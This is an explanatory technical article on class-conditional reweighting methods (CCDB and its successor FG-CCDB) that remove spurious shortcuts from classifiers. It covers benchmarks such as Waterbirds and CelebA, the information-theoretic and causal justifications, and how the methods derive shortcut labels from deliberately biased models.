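# Reweighting training examples within each class to remove spurious shortcuts

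## Shortcuts, groups and what example weights can change

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and a feature that holds in the training set but is not part of what the label means. Most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well on them by recognising sand, and then fail on a camel in a field. Several remedies change how much each training example counts, without changing the network. One of them, intra-class reweighting, chooses the weights separately within each class so that the misleading feature becomes equally common in every class and stops predicting the label. Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, proposed a method of this kind, CCDB, which does not need anyone to mark which examples contain the shortcut.

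### How a shortcut arises

The usual first test for such methods is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

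The bird's shape is a core factor, meaning a feature that defines the class. The background is a spurious factor, or shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in training but does not define the class. All examples that share a label and a value of the spurious factor form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. The last column below shows an ordinarily trained classifier's test accuracy on each group, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured in *Just Train Twice*.

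| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Follows the shortcut? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | yes | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | no | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | no | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | yes | 96.3% |

Examples are bias-aligned if they follow the dominant link between shortcut and label, and bias-conflicting if they break it. Here 4,555 of the 4,795 images are bias-aligned, so a rule that uses only the background, predicting landbird on land and waterbird on water, is right 95% of the time.

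Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the classifier $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is large when the prediction for image $x_i$ is far from its label $y_i$. Every image counts the same, so only 240 images penalise the background rule.

A network seems to use the background because it is easier to learn, even though the bird itself predicts the label better. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested this idea on handwritten digits, giving each digit its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network with unbiased training data. When the task was to name the colour instead, with the digit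 as the potential shortcut, the bias did almost no harm (99.97% against 100%). They also found that the loss on bias-aligned examples drops early in training, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and falls only later.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small network. The label depends jointly on two input bits, and a third bit agrees with the label most of the time. Under standard gradient training, the network learns the third bit first. As the input grows longer, accuracy approaches 1 on examples where that bit agrees with the label and 0 on examples where it doesn't. The theorem assumes that the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero, a harsher condition than in Waterbirds. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually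 learns the true rule too, but keeps the shortcut.

Real networks appear to learn both the shortcut and the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network with ERM on their own copy of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%. The network could recognise the birds, but it relied too heavily on the background whenever there was one.

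### What the average hides

Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. For ERM on Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues list an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. The gap is wider on CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. Average accuracy is 95.6%, but accuracy on blond men, the worst group, is 47.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

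The arithmetic for Waterbirds is simple. By convention the average weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training set:

$$0.730 \times 99.3 + 0.038 \times 73.3 + 0.012 \times 72.6 + 0.220 \times 96.3 \approx 97.3.$$

The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the groups so that the average would describe data like the training data. Under this weighting, a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would still average about 96.5%. The ERM classifier in the table averages 97.3%, but it would score roughly 86% by a plain count of correct test images. The failure is easy to miss in practice because an ordinary held-out sample resembles the training data and contains the same shortcut.

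Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how bad the failure is. One of the ERM models that Sagawa and colleagues trained had the same 97.3% average but only 60.0% accuracy on its worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large network parameters, the average fell to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. The ERM baseline therefore depends on how the model was trained, and worst-group figures are also noisy. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 47% on that group has a sampling error of almost four percentage points.

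### The other benchmarks

The gender imbalance behind CelebA's shortcut is mostly in the blond class, which has 22,880 women and 1,387 men in the training set. The non-blond class is 48% men.

CivilComments contains online comments that raters marked as toxic or not. *WILDS* (2020) describes the shortcut as the mention of any of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Some papers merge the identities into one yes-or-no attribute and score four groups, while Liu and colleagues score sixteen overlapping groups. Worst-group figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The link between these mentions and toxicity is much weaker than the link between shortcut and label in Waterbirds. In the merged version, 58% of toxic training comments mention an identity, compared with 38% of the rest.

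Coloured MNIST is the digit dataset from the experiment above. Corrupted CIFAR-10 similarly has ten kinds of object, each of which mostly appears with its own type of image corruption, such as a particular noise. For both datasets, researchers choose the share of training images that are bias-conflicting, usually between 0.5% and 5%, and report accuracy on a test set without the bias. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, ERM's accuracy on coloured MNIST fell from 77.6% to 35.3% when the share of bias-conflicting training images was reduced from 5% to 0.5%.

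UrbanCars, from *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), has two shortcuts, to test whether reducing a classifier's reliance on one increases its reliance on the other. The classes are urban and country cars, with 4,000 training images each. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background matches the class in 95% of images, and a second object independently matches it in 95%. Both therefore conflict with the class in only about 20 of the 8,000 images. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), ERM reached 98.5% accuracy on data like the training set and 20.0% on its worst group. Accuracy fell by 8 points when only the background conflicted with the class and by 10 when only the object did, but by 61 when both did.

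### Who has to know the groups

People can address the problem directly if they know which group each example belongs to, but they usually don't, because someone has to suspect the shortcut and then label every example for it. Zhao and colleagues therefore sort methods by whether they need these group labels in both training and validation, only in validation, or not at all.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, needs them for every training example. Where ERM minimises the average loss over all examples, Group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst group:

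$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

with $n_g$ the number of examples in group $g$. In practice the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises the weight of groups with high loss, and scales each training update by the weight of the example's group. It works well only with strong regularisation or early stopping. A large network can otherwise fit every training image, and then no group has any loss left to minimise, even if the network still fails on new waterbirds on land.

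Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, needs group labels only for a small set of examples in which all groups are equally large. It trains a network with ERM as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on that small set. This builds on the grey-background result. If the network already represents the bird, changing how the last layer combines bird and background may be enough. Because both methods use group labels, they serve as reference points in papers on methods that do not.

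Methods that have group labels only for the validation data use them to choose settings, such as how long to train. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains a classifier briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Its results depend heavily on these labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned the method for average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

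CCDB is one of the methods that use no group labels, but group information can still influence such methods' results through the validation set. Half of the Waterbirds validation set is bias-conflicting by construction, so even average accuracy on it favours classifiers that ignore the background. Zhao and colleagues also list ERM under "no group labels", yet their ERM figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM on worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. A validation set drawn from the same biased source as the training data would be less helpful. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this case in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and concluded that having so few minority examples makes the choice of model and settings unreliable.

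### What a weight can and cannot change

A sample weight $w_i$ multiplies the loss of example $i$, or equivalently (on average) sets how often training draws that example. Either way the classifier learns as if the data came from a different distribution. If the original data follow a distribution $P$, the weighted data follow

$$Q(x,y) \propto w(x,y)\,P(x,y).$$

If each of the 56 waterbirds on land has a weight of 10 and every other image has a weight of 1, that group counts as much as 560 images. Its share of the total training weight rises from 1.2% to 10.6%.

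The class-conditional distribution $p(z|y)$ describes how the features $z$ are distributed among the examples of one class $y$. If the only feature is the background, it is 95% land and 5% water for landbirds, and 5% land and 95% water for waterbirds. The marginal distribution $p(z)$ is the distribution of $z$ over the whole training set, here 74% land and 26% water.

Entropy measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The general formula for a label is $H(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. For Waterbirds this comes to 0.78 bits, less than a fair coin because 77% of the birds are landbirds. Once the background $s$ is known, only 0.24 bits of uncertainty remain; this is the conditional entropy $H(y|s)$. (Nam and colleagues call a dataset biased when this quantity is close to zero for some attribute other than the label.) Mutual information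 is the difference,

$$I(y;s) = H(y) - H(y|s) \approx 0.54 \text{ bits},$$

and it measures how much the background gives away about the label. It would be zero if landbirds and waterbirds had the same mix of backgrounds, and weights can bring that about.

Weights cannot create examples. Where $P$ is zero, $Q$ is zero whatever the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained on a version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting images, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 38.4%. No reweighting of that training set could have added a waterbird on land. Even in the standard version, a larger weight repeats the same 56 pictures and adds no new species or poses. It also increases the effect of any labelling mistakes. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels. A mislabelled image in a small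 group may get a very large weight.

Fixed weights can remove the statistical link between background and label, but that alone does not guarantee the best possible worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues showed that when the loss is convex in the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the Group DRO solution is a minimiser of the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so such weights may not exist for them.

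Unequal weights also cost data. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted set is worth. Four examples with equal weights are worth four. With weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1 they are worth 1.9, since one example dominates. Weighting Waterbirds so that all four groups have equal total weight leaves an effective sample size of about 650 out of 4,795.

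## Why matching each class to the marginal removes the shortcut

In Waterbirds, the background supplies about 0.54 of the 0.78 bits needed to identify the label. CCDB chooses weights to remove this information. Zhao and colleagues state the aim as maximising $H(y|z_s)$, the conditional entropy of the label $y$ given the spurious factor $z_s$. If the weights succeed, knowing the background does not help predict the label.

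### From uncertainty to matched distributions

Since $I(y;z_s) = H(y) - H(y|z_s)$, maximising $H(y|z_s)$ is the same as minimising

$$-H(y|z_s) = I(y;z_s) - H(y).$$

The next step is to rewrite the mutual information, which compares the joint distribution of label and shortcut with what it would be if the two were unrelated:

$$I(y;z_s)=\sum_{y,z_s} p(y,z_s)\log_2\frac{p(y,z_s)}{p(y)\,p(z_s)}.$$

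Substituting $p(y,z_s)=p(y)\,p(z_s|y)$ cancels $p(y)$ inside the logarithm and leaves

$$I(y;z_s)=\sum_y p(y)\sum_{z_s}p(z_s|y)\log_2\frac{p(z_s|y)}{p(z_s)}=\sum_y p(y)\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p(z_s|y)\,\|\,p(z_s)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore the average KL divergence between each class's shortcut distribution and the marginal, weighted by class share. In Waterbirds, the divergence is 1.59 bits for waterbirds but only 0.22 bits for landbirds, which are close to the marginal mainly because they make up most of it. The weighted average is $0.768 \times 0.22 + 0.232 \times 1.59 \approx 0.54$ bits, as before.

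The full quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p(z_s|y)\,\|\,p(z_s)\right]-H(y).$$

Zhao and colleagues identify two causes of spurious correlation from it. The first term is large when the classes have different shortcut distributions, which they call distribution imbalance. The second term is best when all classes are the same size, so unequal class sizes, or class imbalance, make the total worse.

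Only the divergence term addresses the shortcut. Once the divergences are zero, the background carries no information about the label, whatever the class sizes. Equalising the classes in Waterbirds without changing the backgrounds within them would raise the mutual information from 0.54 to about 0.71 bits, because there would be more uncertainty about the label for the background to resolve. The entropy term is still useful because it protects small classes and rules out a degenerate solution in which all the weight goes to landbirds. With only one class left to predict, that solution would also bring the mutual information to zero.

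In CelebA, class imbalance is the larger of the two terms. Gender provides only 0.08 bits of information about hair colour, while the label's entropy is 0.61 bits, which is 0.39 bits less than equal classes would give. Yet ERM does worse on blond men than on any group in Waterbirds, so the mutual information in a training set is a poor predictor of how badly a classifier will fail.

### The exact weights for Waterbirds

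When people know the shortcut, they can calculate the weights directly. To turn a class's background distribution $P(s|y)$ into the marginal $P(s)$, they multiply the weight of every image in a group by

$$m(s,y)=\frac{P(s)}{P(s|y)}.$$

Land is the background in 74.1% of all images but only 5.0% of waterbird images, so each image of a waterbird on land gets a multiplier of about 14.7. The last two columns below show each group's share of the total weight when both classes also count equally. The first matches the backgrounds in each class to the marginal, and the second gives all four groups equal weight.

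| Group | Share of its class | Multiplier | Weight share, marginal matched | Weight share, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95.0% | 0.78 | 37.1% | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 5.0% | 5.18 | 12.9% | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 5.0% | 14.7 | 37.1% | 25% |
| Waterbird on water | 95.0% | 0.27 | 12.9% | 25% |

Both classes end up with about 74% land and 26% water, so the mutual information falls to zero. The multipliers alone leave the class sizes unchanged and raise $H(y|s)$ from 0.24 to 0.78 bits. CCDB also requires the weights in each class to sum to one, which gives the two classes equal total weight and raises $H(y|s)$ to 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. The rule that uses only the background was right on 95% of the training images but is right on exactly half of the weighted data.

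These multipliers are older than CCDB. In *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) used the weight $P(y)P(s)/P(y,s)$, which is the same quantity in different notation. Every training example had a shortcut label. They assumed that the class label and the shortcut together produce the image, that neither causes the other, and that the class label affects the image only through features that can be recovered from it. Under these assumptions, they proved that the best predictor on the reweighted distribution uses only those core features. Its expected loss also stays the same when the link between class label and shortcut changes, as long as the class proportions stay fixed.

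Weights cannot create missing examples, so the proof also requires that every combination of label and shortcut with positive probability in the target distribution occur in the training distribution. This condition is called overlap.

### Why the marginal and not equal groups

Independence requires only that every class have the same shortcut distribution, so equal groups, with half land and half water in each class, also work. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that its theoretical results do not depend on which common distribution is used, provided that every shortcut value keeps a positive probability. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022) also leaves the common distribution unspecified, requiring only classes of equal size and a label unrelated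 to the shortcut.

What the marginal offers is convenience. Anyone can estimate the distribution of features over the whole training set, whereas equalising groups requires knowing which group each example belongs to. For continuous features there may be no obvious groups to equalise. Zhao and colleagues also keep the target fixed at the original marginal while they choose the weights, because a target that moved with the weights would allow many different solutions. If $q$ is the fixed target and $p_w$ the weighted distribution, then

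$$\sum_y p_w(y)\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p_w(z_s|y)\,\|\,q(z_s)\right]=I_w(y;z_s)+\mathrm{KL}\left[p_w(z_s)\,\|\,q(z_s)\right].$$

Both terms on the right are non-negative, so if the left side reaches zero, the mutual information must be zero. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace the divergence with a distance that is easier to compute.

The choice of target matters when data is limited. *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), the successor to CCDB, describes matching the marginal as more flexible than group balancing because it leaves imbalances within each class alone. On Waterbirds, however, matching the marginal gives an effective sample size of about 385, compared with about 650 for equal groups, because the 56 waterbirds on land carry 37% of the total weight instead of 25%. The common mix with the largest effective sample size,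 about 850, would be roughly the reverse of the marginal, 26% land and 74% water, because landbirds on water are less scarce than waterbirds on land.

Zhao and Zhang also call their reweighting more aggressive than group balancing, with a ratio of 1,000 between the largest and smallest weights, compared with 100. The difference seems to come from an extra division by group size in their formula for the weight of a single example. Exact matching does not explain it, because on Waterbirds both schemes give a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land.

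Both choices have a drawback if the shortcut would still have been useful after deployment. Most photographs of ducks probably show water, and a classifier that ignores the background can't use that evidence. Wang and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on balanced data has the lowest worst-case loss across possible environments, provided those environments are diverse enough. For every environment in which the shortcut and label are linked, there must be another in which a classifier trained on the first does worse than guessing.

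### The causal argument

Zhao and colleagues also justify the objective with a causal graph. An unobserved confounder $u$, such as where the photograph was taken, influences both the core factor $z_c$ and the spurious factor $z_s$, and both factors influence the label $y$. The core factor is connected to the label directly, through $z_c \rightarrow y$, and through a backdoor path, $z_c \leftarrow u \rightarrow z_s \rightarrow y$. The backdoor path creates an association between the core factor and the label that the core factor does not cause. For example, a photograph that shows a duck's shape is more likely to have been taken by a lake, and so is more likely to have a water background.

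To isolate the direct effect, they use a standard formula from causal inference:

$$p(y|do(z_c))=\sum_{z_s}p(z_s)\,p(y|z_c,z_s).$$

The notation $do(z_c)$ means setting the core factor by intervention, like putting a different bird in front of the same background. Ordinary conditioning averages over $p(z_s|z_c)$, the backgrounds that usually accompany this kind of bird, while the formula averages over all backgrounds in their overall proportions. The two averages agree if $p(z_s|z_c)=p(z_s)$, called covariate balance, so weights that produce this balance imitate the intervention.

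CCDB has no direct access to $z_c$, so the last step replaces it with the label $y$. Zhao and colleagues argue that the core factor and the label have a strong one-to-one correspondence. With this substitution, covariate balance becomes $p(z_s|y)=p(z_s)$, and the divergence term is zero when this condition holds.

The graph is an odd description of image classification, because the arrow from $z_s$ to $y$ means that the background helps determine which bird is in the picture. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) set aside a similar graph, in which the shortcut lies on a backdoor path and shares a hidden cause with the core factor. They found that, without further assumptions, one cannot determine whether the relation between core factor and label stays the same across subsets of the data. The graph of Makar and colleagues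 seems to fit Waterbirds better, and with that graph the argument needs no backdoor adjustment. If the bird's shape depends only on its class, and the weights make class and background independent, then shape and background are independent.

The one-to-one assumption also makes the causal adjustment redundant. If the core factor fully determines the label, then $p(y|z_c,z_s)=p(y|z_c)$ for every background, and the formula gives the same answer with or without balancing. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) illustrates this with CelebA, where the hair colour in the picture determines the label, so the best possible predictor on the biased data already ignores gender. The paper attributes shortcut learning to ordinary training, which tends towards the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. It proves that this tendency makes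 a linear model with a perfect core feature and an imperfect shortcut depend more on the shortcut.

So when the assumption holds, $p(y|z_c)$ has no bias for the weights to correct. If the weights help, it is by changing what the network learns from limited data. Under ERM, the background rule is an easy way to reduce the loss early in training, but after reweighting it no longer is.

### When the label is a poor substitute for the core factor

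Balancing the backgrounds in a class does not necessarily balance them for each kind of bird in it. Suppose a waterbird class has 50 ducks, all on water, and 50 gulls, of which 40 are on water and 10 on land. If the target is half land and half water, the 10 gulls on land get half of the class's weight. The class is now balanced, but gulls on land have 69% of the total gull weight, while all the ducks are still on water. The weights also raise the gulls' share of the class from 50% to 72%. So $p(z_s|y)=p(z_s)$ holds but $p(z_s|z_c)=p(z_s)$ does not, and the classifier still has no evidence about ducks on land. Waterbirds largely avoids this problem because its backgrounds were chosen by class, but datasets of natural photographs are less likely to avoid it.

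A few wrong labels are enough to cause a different problem. If someone mislabelled 17 of the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds, an error rate of 0.5%, these images would join the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up 23% of a group that carries about 37% of the total weight.

Random label errors also break the step from core factor to label. Suppose two classes are equally large, the background matches the true bird 95% of the time, and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. Weights that make the recorded label independent of the background still leave the true bird matching its background in 92% of the weighted data. Among the true landbirds in that weighted data, the label is correct for 53% of those on land and 89% of those on water. Balancing against the true bird would have left both figures at 75%. The bird's shape still predicts the label better than the background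 does, but only barely on the usual backgrounds, and a classifier would now be more confident on the unusual backgrounds, reversing the original shortcut.

This result depends on how the label errors arise. Wang and colleagues use coloured digits with 25% label noise, where the colour depends on the recorded label and not the digit's shape, so shape and colour are unrelated among examples with the same recorded label. Matching the distribution of colours across labels then also makes shape and colour independent overall, and the noise causes no such problem.

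Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study predictors whose output would not change if only the shortcut changed. They show that the condition such a predictor must satisfy depends on the causal structure of the data. If the label causes the features, the predictions must be independent of the shortcut within each class. If the features cause the label, and a hidden common cause links the label and the shortcut, the predictions must be independent of the shortcut over the whole dataset. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and a method that enforces the wrong one may discard useful information or fail to remove the shortcut.

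Making the label independent of the shortcut removes part of this conflict, because any predictor that meets the within-class condition on the weighted data then also meets the other condition. But it does not show that the within-class condition was appropriate. In CivilComments, for example, people read a comment and then judged it, so the features arguably cause the label.

### Why the features must be spurious

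Puli and colleagues found that reweighting can fail even when it makes the label exactly independent of the shortcut, because some features mix the two. In one of their examples, the label $y$ and shortcut $z_s$ are continuous, and the input includes a noisy measurement of $y-z_s$. When $y$ and $z_s$ are independent, this measurement rises with $y$, so a predictor trained on balanced data will use it. But if $z_s$ equals about $2y$ in a new environment, the measurement falls as $y$ rises. The contrast between a bird and its background could be a feature of this kind. Their solution is to learn a representation $r(x)$ such that, in the balanced distribution, the shortcut adds no information about the label once $r(x)$ is known. They proved that predictions from such a representation do at least as well as predictions that ignore the input, however the label and shortcut are related, which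 reweighting alone does not guarantee.

A more immediate problem for CCDB is that it does not observe $z_s$. It works with a feature vector $z$ from a network, and that vector may also contain core features. In that case

$$I(y;z)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_c|z_s).$$

Reducing the left side to zero also removes the second term on the right, which is the information about the label that the core features add to the shortcut. Suppose webbed feet are visible on 80% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds. Given the class sizes in Waterbirds, they are then visible on 26% of all birds. Matching each class to this marginal multiplies the weight of waterbirds with webbed feet by 0.33, waterbirds without them by 3.7, and landbirds with them by 2.6. Webbed feet are then equally common in both classes and no longer help to tell them apart. The calculation is the same as for the backgrounds, and it does not distinguish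 a feature that defines the class from one that merely accompanies it.

If a core feature separates the classes perfectly, no weights can make each class match the marginal, because neither class contains examples with the other's value of that feature. An algorithm that minimises the remaining distance will tend to give more weight to the examples that look most like the other class. In a toy dataset where shortcut and label were unrelated, Zhao and colleagues found that their weights emphasised points near the boundary between the classes. They consider this a benefit because it improved performance in ambiguous regions. With real images, the same weighting could also emphasise atypical or mislabelled examples.

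Sometimes one feature is both core and spurious. A comment can mention a religion in passing or attack its followers, and only the attack makes it toxic. Mentions of an identity are more common in toxic comments partly because of such attacks, but matching the frequency of mentions across the two classes removes the whole difference, including the part due to attacks. Core and spurious features are more distinct in images of birds, and Zhao and colleagues try to separate them by taking $z$ from a biased model, whose features mostly reflect the shortcut.

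## Obtaining features that carry the shortcut

Features from ordinary training (ERM) encode both the bird and the background, so Zhao and colleagues train an extra network to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible. They use this biased model only to describe the shortcut in each training example, and later train a separate network on the actual task.

CCDB learns a weight for each example from the biased model's feature vectors. FG-CCDB uses the biased model's predicted classes as shortcut labels and computes one weight for each combination of true and predicted class.

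### CCDB: a subset of the data and a compactness penalty

The network in CCDB has a backbone $f_{\theta_1}$, which turns an image into a feature vector $z$, and a final layer $f_{\theta_2}$, which turns $z$ into class scores. Zhao and colleagues train both parts on a random fraction $\gamma$ of the training set. They then drop the final layer and run the backbone over the whole training set to get $z$ for every example.

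They found that features from a network trained on all the data reflect the shortcut less, which they attribute to overfitting. A network that trains on all 56 waterbirds on land can memorise them and give them features similar to those of other waterbirds, so the features contain little information about the unusual background. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, about 28 of the 56 fall outside the subset. A network trained only on the subset cannot have memorised those, so its features for them depend on what it learned from other images, which is mostly the background.

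The training loss has two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k(n_k-1)}\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ y_i=y_j=k}}\big\|f_{\theta_1}(x_i)-f_{\theta_1}(x_j)\big\|^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the subset, $K$ the number of classes and $n_k$ the number of examples in class $k$. The first term is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The second is a compactness penalty, whose strength is set by $\lambda$. It is the average squared distance between the features of two examples from the same class. For each class, this average equals twice the variance of the class's features, summed over all dimensions.

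A network can lower this penalty by discarding whatever varies within a class, such as species and pose, and keeping what most of the class shares. In a biased dataset, most of the class shares the shortcut, so Zhao and colleagues expect examples with similar shortcuts to cluster together. But the penalty does not itself favour the shortcut. All waterbirds share the traits that define a waterbird, while only 95% share a water background, so features that encoded only those traits could be at least as compact. The penalty probably strengthens whatever the network is already learning, which is the background if the network learns that first.

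Zhao and colleagues checked the penalty's effect with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The features were arranged mainly by class without the penalty, but more by background in Waterbirds and by noise type in corrupted CIFAR-10 when it was added. The clusters also looked more Gaussian (bell-shaped), which suits CCDB because CCDB compares distributions only by their means and covariances. The penalty made little difference to final accuracy on CelebA and coloured MNIST, but it added up to 16 percentage points on small or complex datasets such as Waterbirds and corrupted CIFAR-10. A good part of CCDB's benefit can therefore depend on how the features were trained before reweighting.

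The settings differ between datasets (an epoch is one pass through the data):

| Dataset | Fraction of data, γ | Penalty strength, λ | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 |
| CivilComments | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |

### How much data the biased model should get

To choose $\gamma$, Zhao and colleagues tried 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the training data. On coloured MNIST, the features clustered more clearly by colour with every reduction. On Waterbirds, clustering by background also became clearer at first but weakened at 10%, probably because too little data remained. A 10% sample has about 480 images, and only five or six of them show a waterbird on land.

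Worst-group accuracy was highest with $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 0.5, although the setting for coloured MNIST is 0.1. The ablation compares values of $\gamma$ by the final classifier's worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. Someone without these labels would need another way to choose $\gamma$, and the table suggests that no single value suits every dataset.

Zhao and colleagues also checked the features more directly by computing how strongly each feature dimension correlates with the class and with the shortcut on test data. Before reweighting, most dimensions correlated strongly with the shortcut and weakly with the class. That is what the method needs, although the remaining dimensions may still carry class information.

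### FG-CCDB: retraining on the most confident half

Zhao and Zhang drop the compactness penalty and make the training data itself more biased. They call the procedure multi-stage data-selective retraining:

1. Train a network with ERM on a random 10% of the training set.
2. Run it over the whole training set and, within each class, keep the fraction $\beta$ = 50% of examples with the highest confidence.
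3. Train a new network with ERM on the examples kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for three rounds by default, and use only the last network.

The first network does better on bias-aligned examples, so these should make up most of the confident half. In Waterbirds, step 2 keeps 1,841 of the 3,682 landbirds and about 556 of the 1,113 waterbirds. Since 1,057 waterbirds are on water, a ranking that put all of these first would fill the waterbird half without including any on land. The next network would then have no examples that contradict the background rule.

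For this to work, confidence must be the probability that the network assigns to an example's own label. If it were the probability of the top-scoring class, a waterbird on land would also qualify when the network misclassified it as a landbird with near certainty.

The last network's predicted class becomes the shortcut label $s$. Together, $s$ and the true label $y$ place each training example in a table with one row per predicted class and one column per true class. Examples on the diagonal, where the two labels agree, count as bias-aligned, and the rest as bias-conflicting. In Waterbirds, a waterbird that the network classifies as a landbird counts as a waterbird on a land background.

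Zhao and Zhang define $s=i$ broadly, as all the cues that lead the model to mistake examples of other classes for class $i$. These may be a background, a combination of several shortcuts or a pattern that nobody could name. The abstract of CCDB's 2026 conference version similarly covers biases "whether interpretable or not". The method can therefore handle several shortcuts without listing them, but it also treats every error as evidence of a shortcut. A blurred or mislabeled image can end up in the same cell as the waterbirds on land.

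### How accurate the shortcut labels are

Zhao and Zhang compared the predicted cells with human group labels, focusing on the smallest cell, which in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land. Precision is the share of examples placed in that cell that belong there, and recall is the share of examples belonging there that were placed in it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

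Multi-stage retraining had a higher F1 than two earlier methods on all four datasets in the comparison. *Just Train Twice* had low precision because many of the examples its first model misclassified came from the majority groups. XRM, from Pezeshki and colleagues, trains two networks on separate halves of the data and flips some labels during training to make the networks more biased. It had low recall because it mistook many minority examples for majority ones. These results fit the argument for filtering, since both earlier methods leave more bias-conflicting examples in the biased model's training data.

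The labels are still far from perfect. The table below gives the F1 score for the smallest cell at three values of $\beta$. The second column gives the lowest share of bias-aligned examples in any class.

| Dataset | Lowest bias-aligned share | β = 30% | β = 50% | β = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (5% conflicting) | 95.00% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Waterbirds | 94.97% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
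| UrbanCars | 90.25% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | 51.72% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

If the method placed exactly 56 images in the smallest Waterbirds cell, an F1 of 0.64 would mean that about 36 of them were waterbirds on land. The other 20 would be wrongly placed there, and the method would have missed 20 waterbirds on land.

If $\beta$ is larger than the bias-aligned share of a class, the selection must include some bias-conflicting examples. On the three datasets where that share is at least 90%, keeping 70% doesn't require including any and gives the network more data, and F1 is highest at 70%. Zhao and Zhang recommend 50% because the share is usually unknown, and bias-aligned examples should make up at least half of any class with a dominant shortcut.

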